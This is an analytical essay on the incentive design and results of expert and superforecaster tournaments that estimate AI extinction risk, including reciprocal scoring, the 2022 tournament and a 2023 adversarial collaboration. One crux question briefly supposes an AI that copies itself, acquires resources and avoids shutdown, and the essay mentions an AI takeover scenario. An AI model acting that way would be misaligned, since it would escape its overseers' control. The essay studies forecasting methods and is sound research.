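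The teams ranked the policies in much the same order. For deaths prevented in 2020, the rank correlation between their median estimates was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. It was lower for their 25th and 75th percentiles, at 0.60 and 0.74. For 2021, for which they considered only five of the policies, the correlation was 0.85. The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020.

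A rank correlation can't detect compression because it ignores the size of the estimates. If one team's estimate of lives saved were five times the other's for every policy, both teams would still rank the policies in the same order. They would also do so if they started with that disagreement and then shaded their numbers until they were nearly equal.

Agreement between the two teams also doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate. The forecasters drew on published epidemiological models, clinical research and news stories, so both teams could easily have picked up the same mistakes. Nobody can check most of their answers, because that would require seeing the same pandemic in the United States under different policies. Their forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were far too low.

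For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and at least half of the forecasters thought deaths had at most a 5% chance of exceeding 300,000. Reported deaths had reached almost 317,000 by 29 September.

The payment rule can't fairly be blamed for these misses, because there was no comparison team with a different rule. Karger and colleagues also note that the 2020 forecast resembled other projections from that autumn. Both misses come from a single pandemic that turned out worse than many people expected. They show only that two teams can rank policies very similarly while their pooled forecast of the death toll is badly wrong.

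Later research supports parts of the policy ranking. The forecasters expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to have little effect, and Karger and colleagues cite a European study that found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the forecasters rated a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Both comparisons are rough because the studies define the policies differently.

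The anonymous survey at the end is more informative about compression. As described earlier, seven of the nineteen respondents admitted to sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief. The survey also asked for their reasons, and people could give more than one:

- Seven thought that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was objectively inaccurate.
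- Five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would respond.
- Four thought the other team might be biased in a certain direction.
- Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

The theory of reciprocal scoring anticipates shading for the last two reasons, but the most common reason suggests another kind. If a forecaster moves toward her own team's median because she expects the other team to be near it, she reduces the spread of answers within her team. The platform made this easy by displaying the team's median. We can't tell how much this reduced the spread, because no similar team worked without the payment.

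Karger and colleagues see the agreement between teams as a strength of reciprocal scoring. They argue it shows that the method can avoid forecasts that split into two clusters and are hard to interpret. An official choosing among pandemic policies could reasonably want that. But if beliefs about AI extinction do fall into two clusters, a payment rule that removed the clusters from the reported forecasts would hide the disagreement.

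### Rare events and film revenues

Neither of these studies tested probabilities as small as those in extinction forecasts. The nearest test is by Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who studied how scoring rules affect judgments about low-probability events. One of their rules was proxy scoring, which Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues introduced in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017). Proxy scoring applies an ordinary scoring rule straight away, using a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, it made forecasts significantly more accurate than asking without an incentive, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did.

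This is encouraging because it suggests that people will think harder about rare events even when their pay depends on other people's answers. But Brier scoring is a fairly weak benchmark for small probabilities. As the first section showed, it gives someone who believes 3% almost no incentive to report that instead of 0.38%. Two rules could perform equally well on average even if both were poor at preserving an eightfold disagreement between small probabilities.

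Researchers could test whether peer payment distorts forecasts by using enough rare events. If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is about a 5% chance that none will happen. If each has a 0.38% chance, that figure rises to about 68%. A few hundred resolved questions could therefore show fairly clearly which of two groups had the better estimates, and whether payment for matching had pushed that group toward the worse one. Researchers can't run repeated trials of human extinction, so they would have to use other rare events and hope that people behave similarly.

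Evidence from film revenues is less favourable to peer payment, but also harder to interpret. In *Two information aggregation mechanisms for predicting the opening weekend box office revenues* (2018), Court, Gillen and colleagues field-tested two ways to predict how much films would earn in Australia. In the first, people bet on a film's revenue and the winners shared the pool. The probabilities implied by their bets were statistically indistinguishable from the actual revenues, except for very small films. In the second, called Guess of Guesses, people earned more the closer they came to the median guess.

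Court and colleagues conclude that Guess of Guesses still performed well against the data. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* gives a less favorable assessment because, although the guesses beat random guessing, the same people were much more accurate on other questions where their pay depended on the outcome. Those questions may have been easier, and it isn't clear how much participants knew about the payment rule. The study had 167 participants and no control group, so it can't show whether payment for matching made the forecasts worse.

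### When people can guess what the reference group thinks

In Study 1, participants had good reason to trust the panel they were trying to match. The researchers told them it was exceptional, and it was significantly more accurate on the middle forecasts. In the COVID-19 study, four people suspected the other team of bias, but both teams consisted of forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments, and the teams didn't represent rival schools of thought about the pandemic.

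On questions about oil prices or temperatures, historical data lead everyone to similar numbers, so forecasters give much the same answer whether they work hard on the question or try to match the others. AI extinction has no historical record to produce that agreement. An AI researcher who already knows that the superforecasters give much lower estimates than she does may improve her own estimate without changing her guess about theirs.

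Karger and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their design assumes that the superforecasters' leanings are very hard to infer without studying the question in depth. They contrast it with Scoblic and colleagues (2021), who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. There, forecasters already know roughly where each school stands and have to translate its arguments into probabilities. A dispute between AI experts and superforecasters resembles the China case more than the one Karger and colleagues assume.

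To test for compression under those conditions, researchers could recruit two groups that already disagree about something checkable, such as how quickly AI will improve over the next year, and tell each group what the other predicts. They would then pay half of each group for accuracy and the other half for matching the opposing group's median. If payment for matching makes people shift their forecasts toward the other group's, the ratio between the two groups' medians should be smaller among those paid to match. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with the outcomes to see whether the shift made them better or worse.

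## What did the 2022 tournament pay for, and did the two groups move closer?

The XPT brought together two groups that disagreed about AI and let them read each other's forecasts. Paying people to match others' forecasts should distort their answers most under those conditions. But the organisers paid participants for their predictions of each other's forecasts, not for the numbers that people now quote.

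### Who took part, and in what order

In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment post from spring 2022, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that about 500 people applied and that research assistants worked out who counted as an expert and in which field. He adds that the tournament had more questions about AI than about climate change, so the organisers took more AI experts than climate experts. About 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI.

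Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be interested and available. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. He is less concerned about this, since the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys. If both happened, the tournament lost some of the superforecasters with the lowest estimates and some of the experts with the highest, so even before anyone was paid, the gap between the groups was smaller than it might have been.

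Some of the institute's own posts reverse the group sizes. Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same post records answers from 88 superforecasters on AI risk. Williams's count of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts must therefore be correct.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. The organisers formed teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts from all fields. Members discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
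3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and its members could revise one last time.

Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Each team also wrote a wiki that, according to Williams, gave the best argument for the team's median, plausible arguments for lower and higher forecasts, and the main points of disagreement.

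### What earned money

Participants could earn money for accuracy, for useful arguments and for predicting each other. The organisers put money in escrow and promised accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule for questions resolved by then. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions reaching past 2030, the organisers rewarded participants who accurately predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts in the relevant field.

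Karger, the lead author of both the 2023 working paper and the 2025 journal article, says in the interview that the organisers asked for each person's own "unincentivised belief" on the long-run questions about existential risk, and that the report mostly uses those answers. The 3% and the 0.38% are therefore medians of unpaid forecasts. Karger wanted these forecasts partly so that the results could be compared with earlier surveys, which had also just asked experts what they thought.

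Other descriptions of the tournament give a different impression. Hadshar's overview contrasts the XPT with expert surveys because its forecasts "were incentivized", and calls them the first incentivised public forecasts of existential risk from AI by superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute still wrote in 2025 that the tournament had incentivised accurate forecasting about long-term risks. Clancy (2023) is more careful in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which uses the XPT's figures to estimate whether faster science is worth the danger. Clancy writes that forecasters were in some cases also asked to predict their peers' forecasts and were rewarded for the accuracy of those predictions.

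These statements are compatible if "incentivised" describes the tournament as a whole, since participants did have a financial reason to think about long-run risk. But someone who reads that the 0.38% was an incentivised forecast will probably assume, wrongly, that a superforecaster could have earned more by giving a better number.

### Honesty and effort when only the peer forecasts pay

The XPT's incentives were mostly good for honesty. The prize for matching (π in the 2021 model) was zero for participants' own forecasts, so they had no direct reason to shade those forecasts toward another group's answer.

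In the XPT, an AI expert predicted the median answer of a group that included her. Unless the organisers left out her own answer when scoring her, she could in theory move the median toward her prediction by misreporting her belief. The 2021 design avoided this problem because forecasters predicted the answers of a separate group. With 29 experts answering, the median is the 15th answer in order, and one expert moving from the top half to the bottom half shifts it down by only one place, so probably few would bother to misreport.

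The prizes for useful arguments may have had a larger effect, because people tend to find arguments useful when they already partly agree with them. In the second stage, everyone who voted on a participant's arguments belonged to her own group, so any pull would have been toward that group's view. That would reduce disagreement within the groups without changing the gap between them. From the third stage, voters came from both groups, so the direction of any pull is harder to guess.

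Effort is more of a problem. In the 2021 model, a forecaster's effort grows with the square root of α + π, where α is how much she cares about being right. This still holds if she is paid only for predicting her peers' forecasts and not for her own, as long as research on AI helps with both. She studies the question to win the prize, which also improves her own forecast.

Now suppose she already knows the other group's median. More research on AI won't help her predict it, so her effort on the question itself falls to what she would have chosen with no prize at all. If α and π are equal, that is about 29% less. (This extends the published model and isn't a result from the tournament.)

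By the later stages, many participants must have been close to this situation. They could see their teammates' answers from the second stage, shared a team with members of the other group from the third, and read other teams' forecasts in the fourth. An attentive participant could have estimated both medians quite well from what she had read, without forming any new view about AI. Karger describes the peer forecasts as predictions of a group whose forecasts people couldn't see, which was certainly true at the start but less accurate later.

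The 2021 experiment doesn't settle whether paying people to predict their peers' forecasts improved their own forecasts, because nobody in it made an unpaid forecast of their own alongside a paid prediction of other people's. The control arm did worse than the scored arms, but those participants spent well under an hour on the task, while Clancy says XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours.

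Comments that participants later left on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggest that effort varied. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and said their motivation faded as they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another said they kept going because of commitment, belief in the project, and the money for "good performance and for just keeping at it". Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to an argument between ten-year-olds.

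Readers can reasonably treat the published medians as the considered views of people who did a fair amount of work, some of it for the money. But the payments gave no forecaster a reason to worry about whether their own estimate should be 0.4% or 0.04%.

The forecasts for 2030 may be an exception, because the organisers promised to pay for accuracy on questions ending that year. If those bonuses cover extinction, forecasters stood to be paid for their own extinction forecasts. They would also have had an incentive to report zero, as with any outcome-based prize on extinction questions. That incentive is tiny, because under Brier scoring, reporting 0.02% instead of zero would add only 0.00000004 to the penalty of a forecaster who survives.

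### The medians

Hadshar gives the final medians for AI extinction and for AI catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts in this table are the AI experts only, 30 of whom answered the catastrophe question and 29 the extinction question. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered each question.

| Question | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
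|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |

The gap between the two groups grows in percentage points as the date gets later, but it shrinks as a ratio. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, although both groups consider it very unlikely. For extinction by 2100, the medians differ by a factor of about eight. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Judging by the medians, superforecasters place more than nine-tenths of the century's extinction risk after 2050, while experts place a little under two-thirds there.

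The groups also disagree more about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 than about whether a catastrophe of that size would end in extinction. Their median probabilities of such a catastrophe differ 5.6-fold. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. This is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, about a 1.4-fold difference. The estimate is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

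### Four months of argument

In the interview, Karger gives the AI extinction medians for 2100 at the start and end of the tournament. (The experts' starting figure of 6% is easy to confuse with their final estimate of extinction from all causes, which was also 6%.)

| | First stage | Last stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −24% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −50% |
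| Gap in points | 5.5 | 2.62 | −52% |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 | −34% |
| Gap in powers of ten | 1.08 | 0.90 | −17% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts halved in percentage points but shrank by about a sixth on a log scale. Karger says the ratio went from "maybe a 10x difference to a 10x difference" and doesn't think the groups converged much.

The gap in percentage points shrank mostly because the experts' estimates fell. If the superforecasters' median had halved too, the ratio between the two medians would have stayed at 12, but the gap would still have dropped to 2.75 points, almost exactly where it ended up.

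Both groups lowered their forecasts. If they had been hedging toward each other, the superforecasters should have raised theirs while the experts lowered theirs. The result fits better with the experts becoming less worried, for whatever reason, than with each group moving toward the other.

Karger suggests that the groups may have converged because the superforecasters persuaded some experts, or because the experts were reacting to news at a time when people were paying more attention to AI safety. He reports a p-value below 0.05 for the convergence, but only if each forecast counts as independent, and he tells listeners not to put too much weight on it. The forecasts may not be independent, since people who had argued on the same team for weeks could easily have moved together. With dozens of questions in the tournament, a few would probably have shown some convergence by chance, though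 Karger also saw it for AI extinction by 2050 and for extinction from all causes.

Dropouts also make the comparison harder. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring changes over the tournament and a smaller one for the final medians. He thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much.

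The medians depend heavily on who is counted, as other figures in Hadshar's overview show. After the tournament, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey, and not everyone replied. Among the 78 superforecasters who did, the median tournament forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. Among the 21 AI experts who did, it was 2%, compared with 3%. No one had changed a forecast. Leaving out ten superforecasters and eight experts lowered the medians by 41% and 33%, so dropout could explain much of the halving in the experts' median over four months.

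The institute reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants, which is consistent with the journal article by Karger and colleagues. This result is more reliable than the halving because it is based on the whole tournament rather than one median from 29 people.

### How much people disagreed within each group

The gap between the medians is small compared with the disagreement inside each group. Among all participants who gave a non-zero probability of AI extinction by 2100, the publicly available answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th, a ratio of roughly 390,000. For extinction from nuclear war, the ratio was about 5,700. Seven people put the risk from AI at exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters.

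Among the superforecasters alone, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were much lower. The AI experts' answers for 2030 were even more scattered, varying by a factor of about ten billion. A group of 15 general existential-risk experts agreed most closely about 2100, but even their answers varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

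The two groups' answers overlap heavily, even though the median is 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, a gap of 0.9 powers of ten. If the answers from all participants followed a bell curve on a log scale, the range from one in a million to 37% would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 powers of ten. My guess, based on how each group's answers were spread, is that the standard deviation is 1.7 among superforecasters and 1 among AI experts. If so, a randomly chosen superforecaster would give a higher number than a randomly chosen AI expert about a third of the time.

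The answers vary so widely that how an analyst combines them can matter more than which group she trusts. After conversion to annual risk, the ordinary average of all non-zero answers is about 22 times their geometric average, which treats each tenfold difference equally. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight.

The answers were too spread out for the peer payments to have herded participants toward a common number, or even toward one number per group. But the wide spread doesn't prove that the answers were carefully held beliefs. Karger doubts that people can reliably tell one in a trillion from one in a billion or one in a million when they forecast, and no payment encouraged them to try. Some of the distance between the lowest answers may just come from people writing "almost certainly not" in different ways.

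### The missing comparison group

The XPT could not directly measure how much, if at all, the payments narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts, because everyone worked under the same rules. The organisers would have needed to run the tournament without peer forecasts, or the payments attached to them, for a randomly chosen group of participants, then compare the gap in that group with the gap among the rest.

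The first-stage forecasts can't serve as a baseline unaffected by the reward. Participants knew from the beginning that the organisers would reward them for predicting others, so any effect on their first answers is already included in the 6% and the 0.5%. An expert who tried to guess what superforecasters thought might have lowered her own estimate before first writing it down, and comparing the first and last stages would miss that change.

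The lack of movement counts against the idea that the payments gradually compressed the disagreement. In theory, people paid to match a group shift their answers further toward it as they learn where it stands. XPT participants learned a lot about each other's forecasts over four months. If the payments had influenced participants' forecasts of their own beliefs, the two medians should have moved steadily closer, with the superforecasters' median rising, but this didn't happen. The payments could have pulled the groups together while the arguments pushed them apart by the same amount, but there is no particular evidence for this.

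Comparing questions with different payment rules can't show whether paying for peer forecasts brought the groups closer, because the time horizon changed along with the payment rule. The ratio between the groups' forecasts is 200 for AI extinction by 2030, where the organisers may have paid for accuracy, and 37 for extinction by 2050, where they paid for peer forecasts. It falls again, to 7.9, for extinction by 2100, although the payment rule is the same as for 2050. Ratios between tiny probabilities are often huge and tend to shrink as the probabilities grow, so a longer horizon could lower the ratio without any change in payment.

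Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Disagreement was therefore larger on the long-run questions, which had peer payments, than on the short-run questions, which had ordinary accuracy prizes. This comparison would suggest that peer payments increase disagreement, but again the questions differed in too many other ways for us to learn much about payment.

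The other comparison is with surveys that didn't pay people for matching. Hadshar lists an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom that estimated a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. The XPT's AI experts started at 6% and finished at 3%, so there is no sign that the format greatly lowered what experts were willing to report. But the earlier survey asked different people a differently worded question. There isn't even a rough baseline for superforecasters because, according to Karger, nobody had asked them before.

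A control group might not have helped much at this scale. If the organisers had split each group in half, about 44 superforecasters and 14 or 15 AI experts would have forecast under each set of rules. With the standard deviations assumed above, the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps would be about one power of ten in either direction. The entire gap is 0.9 powers of ten, so even if the payments had halved it, the experiment would probably not have detected the change. Reducing the margin to 0.3 powers of ten, enough to detect a gap that had shrunk by a third, would take about eleven times as many people.

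A cheaper study would follow changes within individuals. Researchers could collect everyone's own forecast before mentioning peer forecasts, pay a random half to predict the other group's forecasts, and then collect everyone's own forecast again. Since most XPT participants barely changed their answers in four months, a systematic shift in the paid half should be much easier to see in these changes than in raw answers that range from one in a million to 37%. The study could also show whether the paid half spent longer on the question or just moved closer to the number they were predicting.

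## Why did the two groups stay apart, and have they moved since 2022?

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters and AI experts hadn't argued properly, and several participants agreed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype. He arrived unprepared to argue that it wasn't. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes both remarks, along with Damien Laird's recollection that comments and messages tailed off as the tournament went on.

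Other participants made different complaints in blog comments after the results came out. One wrote that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Another said that only about a third of their group joined its discussions. A biology expert admitted to going along with everyone else's forecasts on AI because they had little to add. This expert herded even though no prize rewarded matching other people's forecasts on those questions. That can't have affected the 3% figure, which is the median of the AI experts alone.

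If poor discussion explains the gap, a longer and better-run discussion should narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute held one in April and May 2023.

### Eight more weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were XPT participants who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% and had written good explanations. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested or approved these participants.

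The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer unpaid. Hourly pay gave them no reason to move toward the other group's forecast, so the project shows the disagreement as it was without a reward for matching forecasts.

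The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
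| Ratio | 250 | 167 |
| Gap in powers of ten | 2.40 | 2.22 |

The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points and by about 7% on a log scale, and argument seems to have caused little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, another now thought an AI takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and the last gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who raised a forecast only to correct a typo. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

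The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so we can't conclude from the larger gap here (167-fold, compared with eightfold in the XPT) that paying for peer forecasts hid most of the disagreement in the XPT. At the end of the project, the highest sceptic was at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%, so the groups didn't overlap, whereas the XPT's groups overlapped heavily. The question was also broader than the XPT's question about extinction.

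The way the sceptics were selected also weakens the project as a test of whether better discussion changes minds. They had already taken part in the XPT and still gave estimates below 1%, so the selection excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Superforecasters who had never thought much about AI might have changed their estimates more.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched fairly well. Both groups named the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real-world evidence as reasons for a low estimate. Both named the speed of recent progress, the technical difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend, and the pressure on those developers to cut corners as reasons for a high one. Rosenberg and colleagues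 consider this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. This is the direct reply to the sceptics' leading argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each side thinks the other is predicting the outcome that needs a long chain of events. Someone can miss this reply and still summarise the other arguments well.

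Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one of the eleven sceptics was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Still, a lack of time or effort seems to explain little of the disagreement, which hardly changed even though the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours.

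### Events before 2030

The groups may have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things from the next few years. If so, their disagreement should shrink once they see who was right. The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100 the most. They and the organisers came up with about 250 questions. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four.

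One of the best cruxes was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In expectation, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5 (about 5%).

A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, which helps explain why the effect is so small. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. She will drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The weighted average is (0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7), which is 25.

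The two sides can expect that learning whether an event happens will shrink the gap in percentage points, on average, only if they disagree about how likely the event is. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster sees a 50% chance of METR finding these abilities, and would go from 25% to 30% if it did and to 20% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.1% sees only a 1% chance of METR finding them. If the sceptic's 1% estimate is right, the gap will almost certainly fall from about 25 points to about 20. The real crux narrowed the gap far less, which suggests that the two sides' expectations for 2030 were too similar, or too loosely tied to their views about 2100, to explain much of the disagreement.

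In the earlier XPT, too, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-run AI progress, and where they differed, the differences were modest. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

There are two reasons not to dismiss short-run evidence altogether. First, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later believing 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A low estimate therefore limits the expected update, but a surprise could still have a large effect. According to Karger, the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance but would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened. Second, the participants judged each crux separately, and nobody asked them what they would believe after several surprises in a row.

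One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though they can't rule out simple deference. People who earn nothing by matching their peers still expect to follow them to some extent.

### Later dates and wider harms

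The groups looked much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The last row of the table covers the next thousand years and includes extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population through AI that pursues the wrong goals, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Outcome | Period | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
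|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of several severe harms from AI | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts in the second row as closer than those in the first. Their ratio is smaller, but the gap in percentage points is larger. The agreement in the last row is harder to interpret because the period and the list of harms both changed. The ratio there also can't exceed about 3.3, because the lower forecast is 30% and the higher one can't be more than 100%.

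The participants' dates are better evidence that timing matters. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So the sceptics expect very capable machines this century and then roughly four more centuries of human control. Some explained that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

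The XPT's follow-up survey helps separate forecasts of advanced AI's arrival from forecasts of what happens afterwards. Hadshar reports participants' estimates of the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. Participants also answered questions about "transformative AI", meaning AI progress that coincides with world output growing more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year.

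| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

(The first row covers only the people who answered the survey.)

Assuming AGI by 2070 removes only about 18% of the gap between the two groups on a log scale. Allowing another century for extinction to occur removes a further 43%. Judging by these answers, the groups disagree more about how soon extinction would follow AGI than about when AGI will arrive.

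These figures are rough. Only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, and their estimate for 2100 halves when the question is about transformative AI instead of AGI, even though the two concepts are fairly similar. The conditional questions also referred simply to human extinction, without the tournament's detailed definition. Still, the figures fit the 2023 project's finding that much of the dispute is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which no question that resolves by 2030 could settle.

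### Different worldviews or a search for confirmation?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to beliefs that aren't specific to AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

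If the two groups differ in general outlook, they should disagree about other dangers too, and in the XPT they did. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, and by about the same ratio for nuclear war as for AI. This supports the worldview explanation, but the same pattern would appear if people with high estimates of a particular danger tend to specialize in it.

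A commenter on the institute's summary suggested instead that the concerned group relies on long arguments because nothing like an AI takeover has happened before. A sceptic can point to the historical record, while someone predicting a break with it has to explain how the break would come about. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them. To find out whether the two groups reason differently, researchers would need to watch them debate a subject on which precedent favours the concerned group.

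In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues propose a less flattering explanation, that participants may have looked for evidence confirming what they already thought. The lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires. The article suggests that people seek confirmation more freely when no result will soon embarrass them, as with forecasts about 2100. Its main support for this is that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

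That pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses humans, and that this is decades away, will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The bias explanation should also apply to both groups, since a superforecaster who puts the risk at one in a million is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who puts it at 50%.

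If Karger and colleagues are right, though, paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts was a poor substitute for the missing feedback. Forecasters may be embarrassed if they misjudge their peers, but they lose nothing if they are wrong about AI.

The worldview and confirmation explanations are hard to tell apart, since people with different starting assumptions will also find different evidence convincing. Most of the 2023 cruxes resolve by 2030, and participants wrote down in advance how they would respond to many of them. If the side whose forecasts on them were wrong then finds reasons not to update, that would favour the confirmation explanation.

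### The picture in 2026

Since June 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys superforecasters, members of the public, and experts including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Participants do much less work than in the earlier projects. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

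Experts and superforecasters now give almost the same timelines for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which both groups' median forecast was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means an affordable commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

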